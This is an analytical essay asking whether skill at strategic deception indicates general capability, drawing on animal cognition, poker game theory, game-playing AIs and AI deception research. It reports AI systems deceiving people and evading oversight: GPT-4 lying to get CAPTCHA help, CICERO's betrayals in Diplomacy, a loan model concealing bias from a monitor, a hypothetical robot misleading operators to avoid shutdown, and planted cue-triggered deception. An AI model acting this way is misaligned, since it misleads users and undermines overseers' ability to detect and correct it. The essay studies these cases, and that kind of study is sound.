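# Is the capacity for strategic deception a marker of general capability?

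## Strategic deception, general capability and what makes a marker

Strategic deception means causing another agent to hold a false belief because that belief serves the deceiver's goal. A poker player does this by bluffing, and a fraudster by forging a letter. Doing it well seems to take some understanding of what others believe, a plan, and enough self-control to withhold the truth. Researchers in psychology, animal behaviour and AI have therefore often taken skill at deception as a sign of general intelligence. Courtland (2015), in *Detecting Animal Deception*, sketches an evolutionary version of the idea, in which animals that deceive their group-mates well gain resources and offspring, animals that see through the deceit stop losing out, and the contest may reward being slightly cleverer than one's neighbours.

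This question has become practical because researchers now test language models for deception. Someone who sees a high score may take it as a warning about the model's honesty, as evidence that the model is very capable, or as both. Which reading is right depends on the meaning of words that people use loosely, "deception" most of all.

### What counts as strategic deception

*Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023), by the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give another entity a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Later AI research cites this definition, which covers attempts whether or not they succeed. The definition above requires somebody to end up with the false belief, so a lie that nobody believes counts only as attempted deception. Apollo Research also treats "strategic" as a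 matter of degree, because deception can be more or less consistent and well planned, and excludes the pathological liar who tells different people different things with no coherent goal.

Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, sets three conditions for strategic deception. First, the deceiver's behaviour makes someone believe a falsehood or keeps them from believing a truth. Second, the deceiver takes the opposite to be true. Third, the behaviour results from a desire that the victim believe the falsehood, together with a belief that acting this way will make them believe it. Thormann counts any internal state as a belief or desire if its function is to steer behaviour as a belief or desire would, so even a thermostat has a few, all about temperature. But a thermostat cannot deceive anyone, because none of its states concern what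 somebody else believes.

Other writers leave out the deceiver's own beliefs. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, defines deception by its function, as systems causing false beliefs that benefit the system. Thormann objects to definitions of this sort with the example of Mary, who thinks it is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong date. When a friend mocks her for it, she shows him the phone to make him stop, and he comes to believe it is Tuesday too. Mary has caused a false belief that serves her goal, but she was simply mistaken. The definition must therefore also require that the deceiver regards the belief as false, or at least probably false, since people can deceive about things they merely think unlikely, as Apollo Research points out.

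The same clause helps to distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a language model produces false statements fluently but without a purpose. The wording of a statement doesn't show which of the two has happened. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give three possible explanations for a model's false claim that a certain supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack the facts and fill the gap with something plausible. It may have access to the mixed evidence but agree with the user anyway, because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief advances. Only the last is strategic deception, and to establish it Shi and colleagues look for evidence that the model has an objective, that it represents misleading the user as advancing that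 objective, and that it selected the output on that basis.

Counting transcripts that look deceptive can easily mislead. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade shares on inside information and a second to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies having traded, which looks exactly like a cover-up. One way to test the "because" in the definition is to compare two falsehoods. Denying a real trade protects the gains, while confessing to a trade that never took place gains nothing. The coins produce both equally often. If a system produces the first more often than the second, that is some evidence that the gains influence what it says.

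Bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, is harder to classify. According to Frankfurt (1988), in *On bullshit*, a liar has to think he knows the truth, since he is steering people away from it, whereas a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, call this alethic indifference. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants the crowd to think him a patriot and is not trying to plant false beliefs about American history. But Frankfurt adds that the bullshitter does try to deceive people about one thing, which is what he is up to, so he may be a strategic deceiver about himself but not about his subject. A hallucinating model resembles him in its indifference to the truth, but it is much less clear whether it has any purpose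 of its own to misrepresent.

Role-play on request is not deception if nobody comes to believe anything false. An actor playing Iago doesn't deceive the audience, and neither does a chatbot playing a villain for a user who asked for one. The case is harder to classify when a real person might be misled but the goal came from outside. Shkolnikov compares this to someone reading out a misleading script on instruction, where the strategy belongs to whoever wrote the script. Researchers who need examples of deception often put a model into a fictional scenario that encourages it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think it ambiguous whether the model then tries to deceive or just follows an instruction to play a part. They add that a prompt can change what the model takes to be true, in which case its false statement may be honest.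 Calling the behaviour role-play doesn't settle much either, since Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, find many different role-play views and no clear account of what each predicts.

Giving a system a goal and watching what it does is a reasonable way to test whether it *can* deceive, but not whether it *would*, because that depends partly on which goals it has when nobody supplies one.

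### From camouflage to planned lies

Animals provide plenty of cases in which a false belief arises without anything one would want to call a lie. The psychologist Robert Mitchell sorted them into four levels in 1986. Courtland sets out each level with the rule that an animal on it in effect follows:

- At level one the rule is to look or act the same way always. Some plants have parts that resemble a female bee, and the male bee that tries to mate with one pollinates the plant. Nothing the bee does will change the display, although natural selection may change it over generations.
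- At level two the rule has a trigger. An angler fish has a worm-like lure between its eyes, and the lure moves only when prey is present. The fish does not learn this; the whole species does it.
- Level three brings in learning: do again whatever has paid off before. A dog finds that people pet it more when it seems to have a hurt foot, and so it limps around people.
- At level four the animal plans. It fits its strategy to what the victim is doing now and has done in the past, it represents the victim as having beliefs or desires, and it means to change them.

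Levels one and two fall outside strategic deception. False beliefs in birds do explain why a stick insect looks like a stick, because ancestors that fooled more birds left more young, but the insect does not choose how it looks. To satisfy the "because" in the definition, false beliefs must explain the deceiver's own choice of act, and a history in which deception was useful is not enough.

Training can give an AI system the same kind of history. Smith and colleagues apply Mitchell's ladder to AI but merge its two middle levels, because they see no obvious counterpart in a trained model to the line between inborn and individually learned behaviour. One of their examples, taken from earlier work, is a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned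 to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not detect. The model may have planned to conceal what it was doing, or it may only have picked up a habit of harsher wording, which is what Smith and colleagues would expect from such a narrow training environment.

The real dispute is about the learned trick. The limping dog gets its way only because its owner believes something false, so in one sense the false belief serves the dog's goal. But the dog need not know that its owner believes anything. In Courtland's account, an animal at level three treats its victim as a complicated object that yields rewards when handled in certain ways. Strategic deception in the full sense requires the deceiver to choose the act for its effect on the victim's beliefs.

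Primatologists needed a term that did not prejudge this, and Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten supplied "tactical deception" in 1985. *Tactical deception in primates* (Whiten and Byrne, 1988) repeats their definition. An individual deceives tactically when it takes an act from its normal repertoire that it frequently uses honestly, and on rare occasions uses it in a different context, where another familiar individual is likely to misread it, to the actor's advantage. In their example, a baboon fleeing an aggressor suddenly took up the alert posture that baboons adopt on spotting a predator or a neighbouring group, and stared at the horizon. Nothing was there, but the aggressor stopped to look and never resumed the chase.

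In that definition, "normal repertoire" excludes camouflage and special lures. Rarity matters because a signal that is mostly false soon stops working. The victim is "familiar" because these animals live among others who recognise them, and an animal that deceives the same companion too often will become known for it and may lose that companion's help. The definition does not require the baboon to think about what the aggressor believes. Whiten and Byrne treat that as a separate question with its own evidence, so tactical deception includes both learned tricks and planned deceit.

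A recent report on mice shows how hard it can be to place an animal on the ladder. For *Catch me if you can*, d'Isa, Parsons and colleagues (2024) set out wooden boxes near a forest outside Warsaw, each with a single tube as the only way in or out, and filmed the wild mice that came to feed. In 21 of 143 encounters, a black-striped mouse slipped to one side of the opening as another mouse came after it. In the clearest cases, it then kept still until the newcomer had gone past and ran out behind it. The black-striped mice slipped aside in 36% of their encounters with other species, chiefly the bigger yellow-necked mouse, and in 11% of those with their own. d'Isa and colleagues argue that this is intentional tactical deception. They may be right, but a mouse following three simple rules (get out of the way, freeze, leave when the exit is clear) would look much the same on film. Eight of the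 21 dodges were also aimed at another species, and it is doubtful that these meet Byrne and Whiten's condition that the victim be familiar.

To learn more, researchers could change what the victim believes and see whether the deceiver changes its act. More film of the same behaviour would add little. Smith and colleagues suggest this test for a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, when it really wants to play in the garden. If the owner is plainly sceptical and the dog carries on regardless, the whining looks like conditioning. With a language model, researchers can run the same test by rewriting the prompt. Speed of learning is another clue, since Courtland suspects trial and error wherever an animal takes months or years to learn a trick. Evidence of planning is weaker than it looks, because Mitchell's later, six-level version of the ladder puts pretence and imaginative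 planning one step below intentional deception. Courtland agrees that an animal could be capable of both without having any notion of another's beliefs.

### Capacity, propensity and success

Even with the definition fixed, a "deception score" may measure capacity, propensity or success. Capacity is what a system can do when it tries, or when properly prompted to try. Propensity is how often it deceives, without being asked to, in a given kind of situation. Success is how often a particular victim ends up believing the falsehood. Dung (2025) draws similar distinctions in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*. He first sets a minimal condition for being able to deceive at all, which is the ability to produce false beliefs in others to achieve one's own goals. He then separates several dimensions of deception, including skillfulness and deceptive inclination.

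A trial lawyer might be able to lie superbly but never do it. She knows what each listener is ready to believe and which details would make a false story hold up. Because her propensity to deceive is zero, her record shows no evidence of her capacity. That capacity shows only if she is put in a setting where deception is acceptable, such as a bluffing game, and agrees to play properly.

A program on a hotel's website that shows every visitor "only one room left", regardless of bookings, has a 100% propensity to deceive and may have fooled thousands of people. But its capacity for deception is close to zero, because it cannot choose a different lie, adjust for a visitor who has just walked past the empty car park, or tell the truth when that would sell more rooms. The program is at level one in Mitchell's terms, and the goal it serves is the hotel's. It would still rank far above the lawyer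 by frequency of lying or number of people fooled, so if deception is to be evidence of intelligence, we have to measure capacity.

Thormann describes an intermediate case, an AI trained on a single game that allows bluffing. It learns to track how each move affects what its opponent believes, and it plays a misleading move when the false belief would help it win. This system has a real capacity for strategic deception, but it cannot deceive anyone outside the game.

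Success also depends on the victim as much as on the deceiver. A forged invoice that gets past a tired clerk may not get past an auditor. Similarly, Apollo Research points out that an AI needs stronger abilities to fool developers who use targeted countermeasures than to fool those who use none. A success rate therefore means little without a description of the victims, and a fair comparison of two deceivers has to test both on the same victims.

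Published tests for language models measure different things. Smith and colleagues note that MASK, a benchmark (standard test) of honesty, presents its result as a propensity to lie. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and classed 58% as tests of misleading output that arises as a side effect of training, with no goal behind it. All 50 tested outright fabrication, but only 18% tested the omission of relevant truths, and three touched on true statements framed to mislead. A model skilled enough to deceive by selecting true facts could therefore appear honest on most of these benchmarks. How often current models deceive, and whether more capable ones do so more often, are separate questions from whether they can.

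### General capability and the general factor

General capability means competence across many different kinds of tasks. The standard way of estimating it goes back to Charles Spearman, a British psychologist who observed in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others.

If many people or AI systems take a dozen different tests, and those who do well on one tend to do well on the rest, a statistician can calculate a single dimension that accounts for most of the variation the tests share, and score everyone on it. This dimension is the general factor, which psychologists call *g* in humans. A test's loading is the correlation between its scores and the general factor. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two measures have no tendency to rise or fall together.) The square of the loading is the share of the test's variation that it has in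 common with the factor, so a loading of 0.8 means 64% and a loading of 0.3 means 9%.

If two tests had only the general factor in common, their correlation would equal the product of their loadings on it. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 would correlate at 0.4. A higher correlation points to some further link between them.

One way to test whether deception goes with general capability is to measure how strongly a deception test loads on a general factor. The loading describes a group of test-takers, so it can stay high even if one of them, such as a bluffing program, tops the deception test and fails everything else. It also depends on the choice of tests. If deception draws on social skill, it will have a higher loading in a set made up mostly of social tasks than in one made up of arithmetic and engineering. And a factor summarises a pattern of scores without explaining it. Among AI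 models, larger-scale training might raise both deception and mathematics scores even if neither ability made use of the other.

### What "marker" can mean

A marker is an observation that shifts the probability that something else is present. People who call deception a marker of general capability may mean any of four claims, which differ greatly in strength.

People who call strategic deception a marker of general capability may mean that it is a sufficient condition, so that only generally capable agents can deceive. One confirmed deceiver that was bad at everything else would refute this. They may instead mean that the ability to deceive is a necessary condition, so that every generally capable agent has it, and failing a test of deception would show that an agent is not generally capable. The two are easy to confuse because "deception requires general capability" makes *capability*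 the necessary condition and deception the sufficient one. A much weaker claim is that deception and general capability are correlated. Finally, the claim may be causal: general capability might produce deceptive skill, or practice at deceiving might build general capability, as in the evolutionary contest that Courtland describes. A correlation is enough to predict which systems are capable, but predicting how a change in a system's deceptive skill would affect its other abilities requires knowledge of causes.

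Most real markers are correlates, and their usefulness depends on how often they appear with and without the trait they mark. Suppose 40 of 100 AI systems are generally capable, and all 100 take a deception test. Of the 40 capable systems, 36 pass, and of the other 60, only 6 do. A system picked at random has a 40% chance of being capable. If it passes the test, that chance rises to 86%, because 36 of the 42 systems that passed are capable.

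The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence as how many times more often the result occurs when the property is present than when it is absent. Here 90% of the capable systems pass and 10% of the others do, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it, so a ratio of 1 would leave them unchanged. With a ratio of 9, odds of 40 to 60 become 360 to 60, or 6 to 1, which is again a probability of 86%.

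Suppose instead that 24 of the 60 less capable systems pass, because they are specialists like the game-playing AI in Thormann's example. If the capable systems score as before, 60 systems pass and 36 of them are capable. The chance that a passing system is capable is then only 60%, and the likelihood ratio drops to 2.25.

If only the original 6 systems without general capability pass, but developers have trained their capable systems to be so honest that just 12 of the 40 pass, failing becomes much weaker evidence against general capability. In the first case, a fail lowered the chance that a system was capable from 40% to 7%. After the honesty training, 82 systems fail, 28 of them capable, so a fail lowers the chance only to 34%. Four of those 28 would have failed without the training. The other 24 can deceive but don't, like the lawyer who never lies, so for them the test now measures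 propensity instead of capacity.

| | Capable systems that pass (of 40) | Other systems that pass (of 60) | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance of being capable after a pass | Chance of being capable after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 36 | 6 | 9 | 86% | 7% |
| With specialists | 36 | 24 | 2.25 | 60% | 10% |
| With honesty training | 12 | 6 | 3 | 67% | 34% |

The starting proportion also matters. If 5 systems in 100 were generally capable, a positive result on the test from the first case, which has a likelihood ratio of 9, would raise the chance that a system is generally capable from 5% to only 32%.

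### Taking general capability out

All of this assumes that the deception test is the only evidence. Often there are other scores too, and we can use them to test whether deception is linked to a particular ability beyond what general capability explains. The ability discussed most often is theory of mind, which means representing what others believe, know and want, including beliefs one knows to be false. A strong correlation between deception and theory-of-mind scores wouldn't be enough to show such a link, because generally capable test-takers may do well on both tests.

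The partial correlation corrects for this. It is the correlation that remains between two measures once the part of each that a third measure predicts has gone. With D for deception, T for theory of mind and G for general capability, the formula is:

r(D,T without G) = [r(D,T) − r(D,G) × r(T,G)] / √([1 − r(D,G)²] × [1 − r(T,G)²])

Suppose that deception and theory of mind each correlate 0.8 with general capability and 0.7 with each other. General capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between them, so the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.7 − 0.64 = 0.06. The denominator is the square root of (1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.8²), which is 0.36. Controlling for general capability therefore reduces the correlation from 0.7 to 0.06 / 0.36, or about 0.17.

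The accuracy of the correction depends on how well general capability is measured. Suppose the general score is noisy, so that both abilities correlate with it at 0.7 instead of the 0.8 that a better measure would have given. The same formula then gives 0.21 / 0.51, or 0.41, and deception seems to have a fair-sized link of its own with theory of mind, although the test-takers have not changed. The opposite error can occur if the general score comes from a set of tests that already includes theory of mind, because controlling for that score removes part of the link the researcher was looking for.

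## The argument from what deceiving requires

Many people expect deception and general capability to go together before they have seen a single test score, because deceiving somebody seems to take so much. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Strategic deception requires a model of what the victim believes.
2. It requires a plan in which the victim's false belief is one of the steps.
3. It requires control, because the deceiver must hold back the truth and keep the story consistent.
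4. The faculties that supply the model, the plan and the control serve many other tasks as well.
5. So skill at deception indicates general capability.

An accountant who embezzles from her firm fits this description. She has to know which invoices the auditor will look at and what he will conclude from them, alter the right ones before he arrives, and remember a month later what she told him. Somebody who can do all this could probably also run a department or negotiate a contract.

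AI researchers make a similar case with longer lists. *AI Deception*, the 2025 survey, groups nine abilities under perceiving, planning and performing. To perceive an opportunity to deceive, a system needs self-knowledge, a model of the world, theory of mind and situational awareness (understanding its own circumstances, such as whether it is still in training). To plan the deception, it needs long-term planning, strategic reasoning and goal-directedness (working towards the same objective over time). To perform it, the system needs persuasion and the ability to use tools, for instance to alter a log.

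*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case that seems to require most of the abilities on the list. GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and it got a person to solve the puzzle by pretending to be a human with a vision disability. The excuse fit the situation well because it explained why a human would need help with the test.

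The argument has force because the abilities have to work together. A system that cannot plan has no way to use its understanding of the victim. If it can plan but does not know what the victim knows, it will tell lies that the victim can check. One successful deception would therefore be evidence of all the abilities. By the same reasoning, Shi and colleagues expect a strategically deceptive model to encode internally the victim's beliefs and the value of misleading the victim, which a model that merely hallucinates does not need to do.

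A list of abilities that a sophisticated deceiver uses does not show that every deceiver needs them. The hotel program that never changes its message has none of the nine abilities, yet it nearly meets the survey's own definition of deception. The list also has no separate entry for control, only a remark that longer memory helps a model keep a false story consistent. Psychologists have tested the first three premises with experiments on mind-reading, planning and self-control, but games are a good place to start because we know their exact rules and often how the player works.

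### Bluffing as arithmetic

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Kuhn, 1950) gives a complete mathematical solution to a small version of poker. The paper starts from the common view that mathematics cannot analyze the game because bluffing is a matter of psychology, which is how poker players usually think of it.

Alice and Bob play with a pack of three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip (the ante) and gets one card, and nobody sees the third. Alice goes first and may check or bet one more chip. If she checks, Bob may also check or bet. If both check, the higher card wins the antes. Whoever faces a bet can fold and lose the ante, or call by matching it, and then the higher card wins two chips from the other player.

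Suppose Alice holds the queen and has checked, and Bob bets. He has either the king or the jack, which were equally likely when the cards were dealt. With the king he always bets, since he cannot lose. With the jack he can win only by bluffing, which he does with probability *b*. The chance that Alice is facing a bluff is therefore *b* / (1 + *b*).

If she folds, she loses 1 chip. If she calls, she wins 2 chips from a jack and loses 2 to a king, which on average gives her

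2 × *b* / (1 + *b*) − 2 × 1 / (1 + *b*) = −2(1 − *b*) / (1 + *b*).

Calling and folding are equally good when calling yields −1 on average, so 2(1 − *b*) = 1 + *b* and *b* = 1/3. One in four of the bets she faces is then a bluff, and calling yields 2 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = −1, the same as folding.

If Bob bluffed less often, Alice would do best to fold every time, and he would gain by bluffing more. If he bluffed more often, she would always call, and he would lose two chips on each bluff instead of the one he loses by checking. Alice also has to keep Bob from predicting whether she will call. If she always bets her kings and Bob has the jack, he knows when she checks that she has the queen. He then wins 1 chip by bluffing if she folds and loses 2 if she calls, while checking always loses him 1. Bluffing and checking give him the same average result when she calls two times in three.

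This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Bob has the advantage of acting second and wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn's payoff table implies that if Bob never bluffed, the best he could do against an opponent who exploited this would be to lose 1/18 of a chip per hand.

The right amount of bluffing also changes with the stakes. With an ante of *A* chips and a bet of *B*, the same calculation gives a bluffing frequency of *B* / (2*A* + *B*), so Bob should bluff only one time in five when the bet is half the ante. Once the bet reaches twice the ante, Kuhn finds that Bob does just as well by betting only his kings. These games differ only in the number of chips, not in Alice's psychology.

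Bob can play perfectly without a model of Alice's beliefs. He can follow a card that reads "jack, after a check: bet one time in three", and he could have arrived at the same rule by trial and error. The derivation of the rule arguably does contain such a model, because *b* / (1 + *b*) is the probability that Alice should give to a bluff, but only the mathematician needs that number.

It is also debatable whether Alice has been deceived. She may know Bob's strategy in every detail, and she correctly estimates that he is bluffing one time in four. When he does hold the jack, she still thinks a king three times as likely, so she folds. If that counts as a false belief, Bob has deceived her without any model of her mind, and the first premise fails. The premise can be saved by requiring a strategic deceiver to choose the act for its effect on the victim's beliefs, but then Bob's bluff is not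 strategic deception, and a record of good bluffing is no evidence that a player can model what others believe.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) includes Kuhn's game among its tests of language models. Since the game's solution has been in print for decades, a language model could in principle bluff at the right rate from memory.

### Specialists at one game

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers built several programs that used bluffing to beat experts at much larger games. These programs are still the clearest cases of deceptive play without general capability.

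Libratus plays two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10^161 decision points. Brown and Sandholm (2017) had the program play hands against itself, starting with random play. After each hand it calculated how much better or worse every alternative action would have done, added the difference to a running total for that action, and from then on chose actions with high totals more often. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this procedure leads towards an equilibrium strategy, which in poker includes bluffing. Libratus then beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands, by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is a forced opening bet).

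Brown and Sandholm mostly chose not to have Libratus look for weaknesses in its opponents, such as folding too often, because a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit someone can be exploited in turn. Libratus did analyze the professionals' most common bet sizes every night, but it used them to fill gaps in its own strategy, and these improvements worked against any opponent.

Its successor, Pluribus, plays at a table of six. Brown and Sandholm (2019) report that it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands against professionals, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Carnegie Mellon University, where the two developed it, publicised one "massive bluff" that succeeded. Before acting on the hand it has, Pluribus calculates what it would do with every hand it might be holding, and balances these choices so that its bets reveal little about its cards.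 Brown explained in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* that opponents would fold to a player who bet only on good cards.

This calculation considers the other players' point of view in a limited sense, since it covers all the hands that Pluribus could have as far as they know. But Pluribus has no information about who its opponents are and does not adapt to their habits. Computing its basic strategy took eight days on one server and cost about $144 in rented computing.

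DeepNash plays Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues trained it entirely by self-play (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). It does not search ahead or explicitly estimate what the opponent's hidden pieces are. It won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players.

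In one of these matches, DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with a scout, which ranks 2, as though the scout were its 10. The opponent lured the scout towards their spy, the one piece that can capture a 10 by attacking it, then attacked with the spy and lost it. In another match, DeepNash moved its real 10 so boldly that the opponent took it for a weaker piece and lost an 8 to it. Perolat and colleagues call this "deception" and "bluffing" for convenience, because a human observer would naturally use those words.

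These programs count against each of the first three premises. None of the programs needs a model of the particular person it misleads. DeepNash might have formed some internal stand-in for what its opponent suspects, since its input includes what play has revealed about its own pieces, but its bluffs can be explained without one. DeepNash also carries out bluffs that last several moves without looking ahead, because the trial and error took place in training. And it keeps secrets without any sign of self-control. In one match it could have captured a 6 with its 9, which would have revealed the 9. A person might have had to resist the temptation, but DeepNash's strategy gave that move no weight.

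The fourth premise faces the strongest objections. Libratus, Pluribus and DeepNash choose actions well when information is hidden, but each can do so in only one game. The techniques behind Libratus are not specific to poker, as Brown and Sandholm stress, but the strategy those techniques produced is useless for anything else. *AI Deception* describes another way to build such specialists, in which developers reward an agent directly for misleading an observer about its goal. The agent may act ambiguously, so that several goals remain plausible, or accept short-term losses to appear to pursue a different goal. The survey concludes that developers can train deception directly and that it need not be a by-product of complexity.

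A defender of the argument can reply that it concerns deception across many subjects, not just in one game. Deceiving strangers in conversation on any subject, with no chance to practise on them first, takes knowledge and flexibility that no poker program has. That seems right, since a swindler who moves from selling paintings to selling shares has to learn what the new victims know. But then most of the evidence for general capability comes from the range of subjects, not from the deception. A person who could give honest advice on the same range of subjects would impress us nearly as much.

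### The dispute over CICERO

CICERO, which Meta presented in 2022, looks like a more promising case because any deception would have been in ordinary English. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. One part of CICERO plans moves, and a language model writes messages to fit them. Meta trained CICERO to be "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to.

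Park and colleagues concluded from the game transcripts that CICERO was an expert liar. Playing France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised to defend England if anyone moved in there, and then told Germany that England was convinced and they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that CICERO cannot just have changed its mind, because it had agreed on the attack before it made the promise. In another game, its servers went down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, CICERO said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

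Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) reached a rather different view in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, after running 24 games with 69 human players. They used software to compare each player's promises with the moves that followed, and had the human players mark every message they suspected was a lie. CICERO won 20 of the games.

| | CICERO to humans | Humans to other humans |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
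| Messages that the recipient took for a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

CICERO broke its word about half as often as people did, but people suspected it twice as often. These figures don't contradict the transcripts, because a player who seldom lies may still have planned a few betrayals. The software used to detect broken commitments was unreliable, since only about half of the ones it flagged were real. It could check promises against only one move at a time, so it missed insincere alliances, which are much of what Park and colleagues object to.

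Shi and colleagues count CICERO's betrayals as documented strategic deception. The North Sea case is the best evidence for this, but the order of the messages does not show that CICERO reassured England so that England would leave itself open. If that was the reason, CICERO should have reassured the neighbours it was about to attack more often than those it meant to leave alone, and a few transcripts are not enough to test this. The girlfriend excuse is even weaker evidence. A language model trained on human conversation might well produce such an excuse because people do, whether or not it helped to win the game.

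CICERO did not win because of its skill with language, and this result matters more for the argument about capability. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of CICERO with different communication abilities. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), and the data were consistent with no gain, whereas playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. In the games with people, CICERO planned better than the human players but was less persuasive. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) found a further use for its planning ability, using the component that scores moves to flag proposals likely to be deceptive, though still within Diplomacy.

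### From capability to deception

Some of the worry about deceptive AI rests on the reverse argument, that general capability brings with it the capacity to deceive. A general planner has a goal, predicts what would follow from each possible action, and picks the action with the best result. If its world contains people, it has to predict what they will do, which depends on what they believe. Some actions, such as making a statement, change those beliefs, and can make them less accurate. Whenever a false belief would serve the planner's goal better than a true one, the planner will find the lie through an ordinary search for good plans, without needing a special faculty for deceiving.

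*AI Deception* illustrates this with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which might mislead its operators to avoid being switched off before it finishes. The survey holds that a system with enough capability and incentive will inevitably deceive once circumstances trigger it, and that nobody could remove the deception without damaging the system's intelligence. The second claim goes further than the argument does, because a planner that can work out a lie may still have a goal that rules out telling it.

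One objection is that many capable systems have no opportunity to deceive. A program that plans delivery routes may never deal with anyone whose beliefs affect the result. People have opportunities all day, but *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* (Oesch, 2016) cites a survey of over a thousand Americans who told fewer than two lies a day on average, with 5% of the people telling half of all the lies. However, it also cites a study of online dating in which about 90% of men and 75% of women misstated at least one physical characteristic, mostly by a little. Oesch argues that people are generally honest because liars risk their reputations and because a lie works only on listeners who can usually expect the truth. Creating a false belief therefore helps less often than it seems to, and a capable planner may go a long time without deceiving anyone.

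A planner may also lack knowledge of its victim. In *Readable Minds* (2026), language-model agents played long sessions of Texas hold'em, some with a memory that lasted from hand to hand and some without. Only the agents with memory used what they had learned about their opponents to deceive them. Agents without expert knowledge of poker built equally developed models of their opponents but deceived them less precisely. Memory gives an agent information about its opponents without making the underlying language model more capable, so two equally capable systems can differ greatly in how well they deceive a given victim. Pluribus did without such information, but it played a game whose payoffs it could calculate.

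Developers can penalise lying until a model no longer lies in any test, but the model may still be able to deceive. A model that never lies to its users might write an excellent confidence trickster for a novel, which takes much of the same understanding. *AI Deception* reports that deceptive behaviour itself is hard to remove with current training methods when researchers have deliberately planted it to appear only on a particular cue.

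All three objections concern whether a capable system will show that it can deceive, and a careful test might meet them by supplying an opportunity, information about the victim and permission to lie. If every generally capable system then passed, this would establish that general capability brings the capacity to deceive, but a system with that capacity might still lack general capability. The likelihood ratio of a pass also depends on the share of systems without general capability that pass, on which the argument about planners has no bearing.

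In the earlier example with specialists, a pass had a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If all 40 capable systems passed instead of 36, the ratio would rise only to 2.5, and the chance that a passing system is capable would rise from 60% to 62.5%. A fail would rule out general capability, where before it left a 10% chance. So if general planners can always deceive, failing a fair test of deception is more informative than passing one, and how informative a pass is still depends on how rare specialists like Pluribus are.

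## Deception as a sign of theory of mind

Poker programs can bluff without modeling anyone's beliefs, but only after extensive practice at one game. Practice explains much less when a child or a bird misleads a rival in a largely unfamiliar situation, so the deceiver may understand what the rival believes. Psychologists test separately for that understanding and have linked it to deception from the start.

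### The false-belief test

In a typical version of the test, a boy puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard, and the child being tested is asked where he will look when he comes back. The right answer is the old cupboard, and to give it the child has to represent a belief she knows is false. A child who thinks only about where the chocolate is will name the new one. Bloom and German (2000) explain why this is a stricter test than one with true beliefs. If the boy's belief were true, a child could predict what he will do from the state of the world alone, but when it is false she has to understand that he acts on his belief.

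In *Beliefs about beliefs*, Wimmer and Perner (1983) told children two stories of this kind. None of the three-year-olds got both right, compared with 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. The four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly could usually remember where the object had been at first, so forgetting does not explain most of the errors.

The stories then turned to deception. If the boy wants to keep the chocolate from a rival, he will send the rival to the new cupboard, because he thinks the chocolate is still in the old one. His attempted lie is therefore accidentally true. If he wants to help a friend, he will mistakenly send the friend to the old cupboard, which is empty. Children who had passed the first part got this right 85% of the time, whatever their age. It seems that once children can represent a false belief, they can reason about a deception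 that starts from one.

Wimmer and Perner treat deception as evidence of theory of mind. As Keller and Eisenmann (2026) summarise the reasoning in *Understanding Large Language Models*, a deceiver has to make the victim's false belief a sub-goal of the plan, which is impossible without understanding that others can be wrong.

Some deceivers try to change what others do without trying to change what they believe. Courtland's limping dog wants people to pet it and may not know why the limp works. Researchers call an animal a behaviour-reader if it responds to where others are, which way they face and what they did last time, without representing what they see, know or believe. A behaviour-reader and a mind-reader can behave the same way, so an experiment can only distinguish them in a situation where they would act differently.

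### Jays and ravens that hide food

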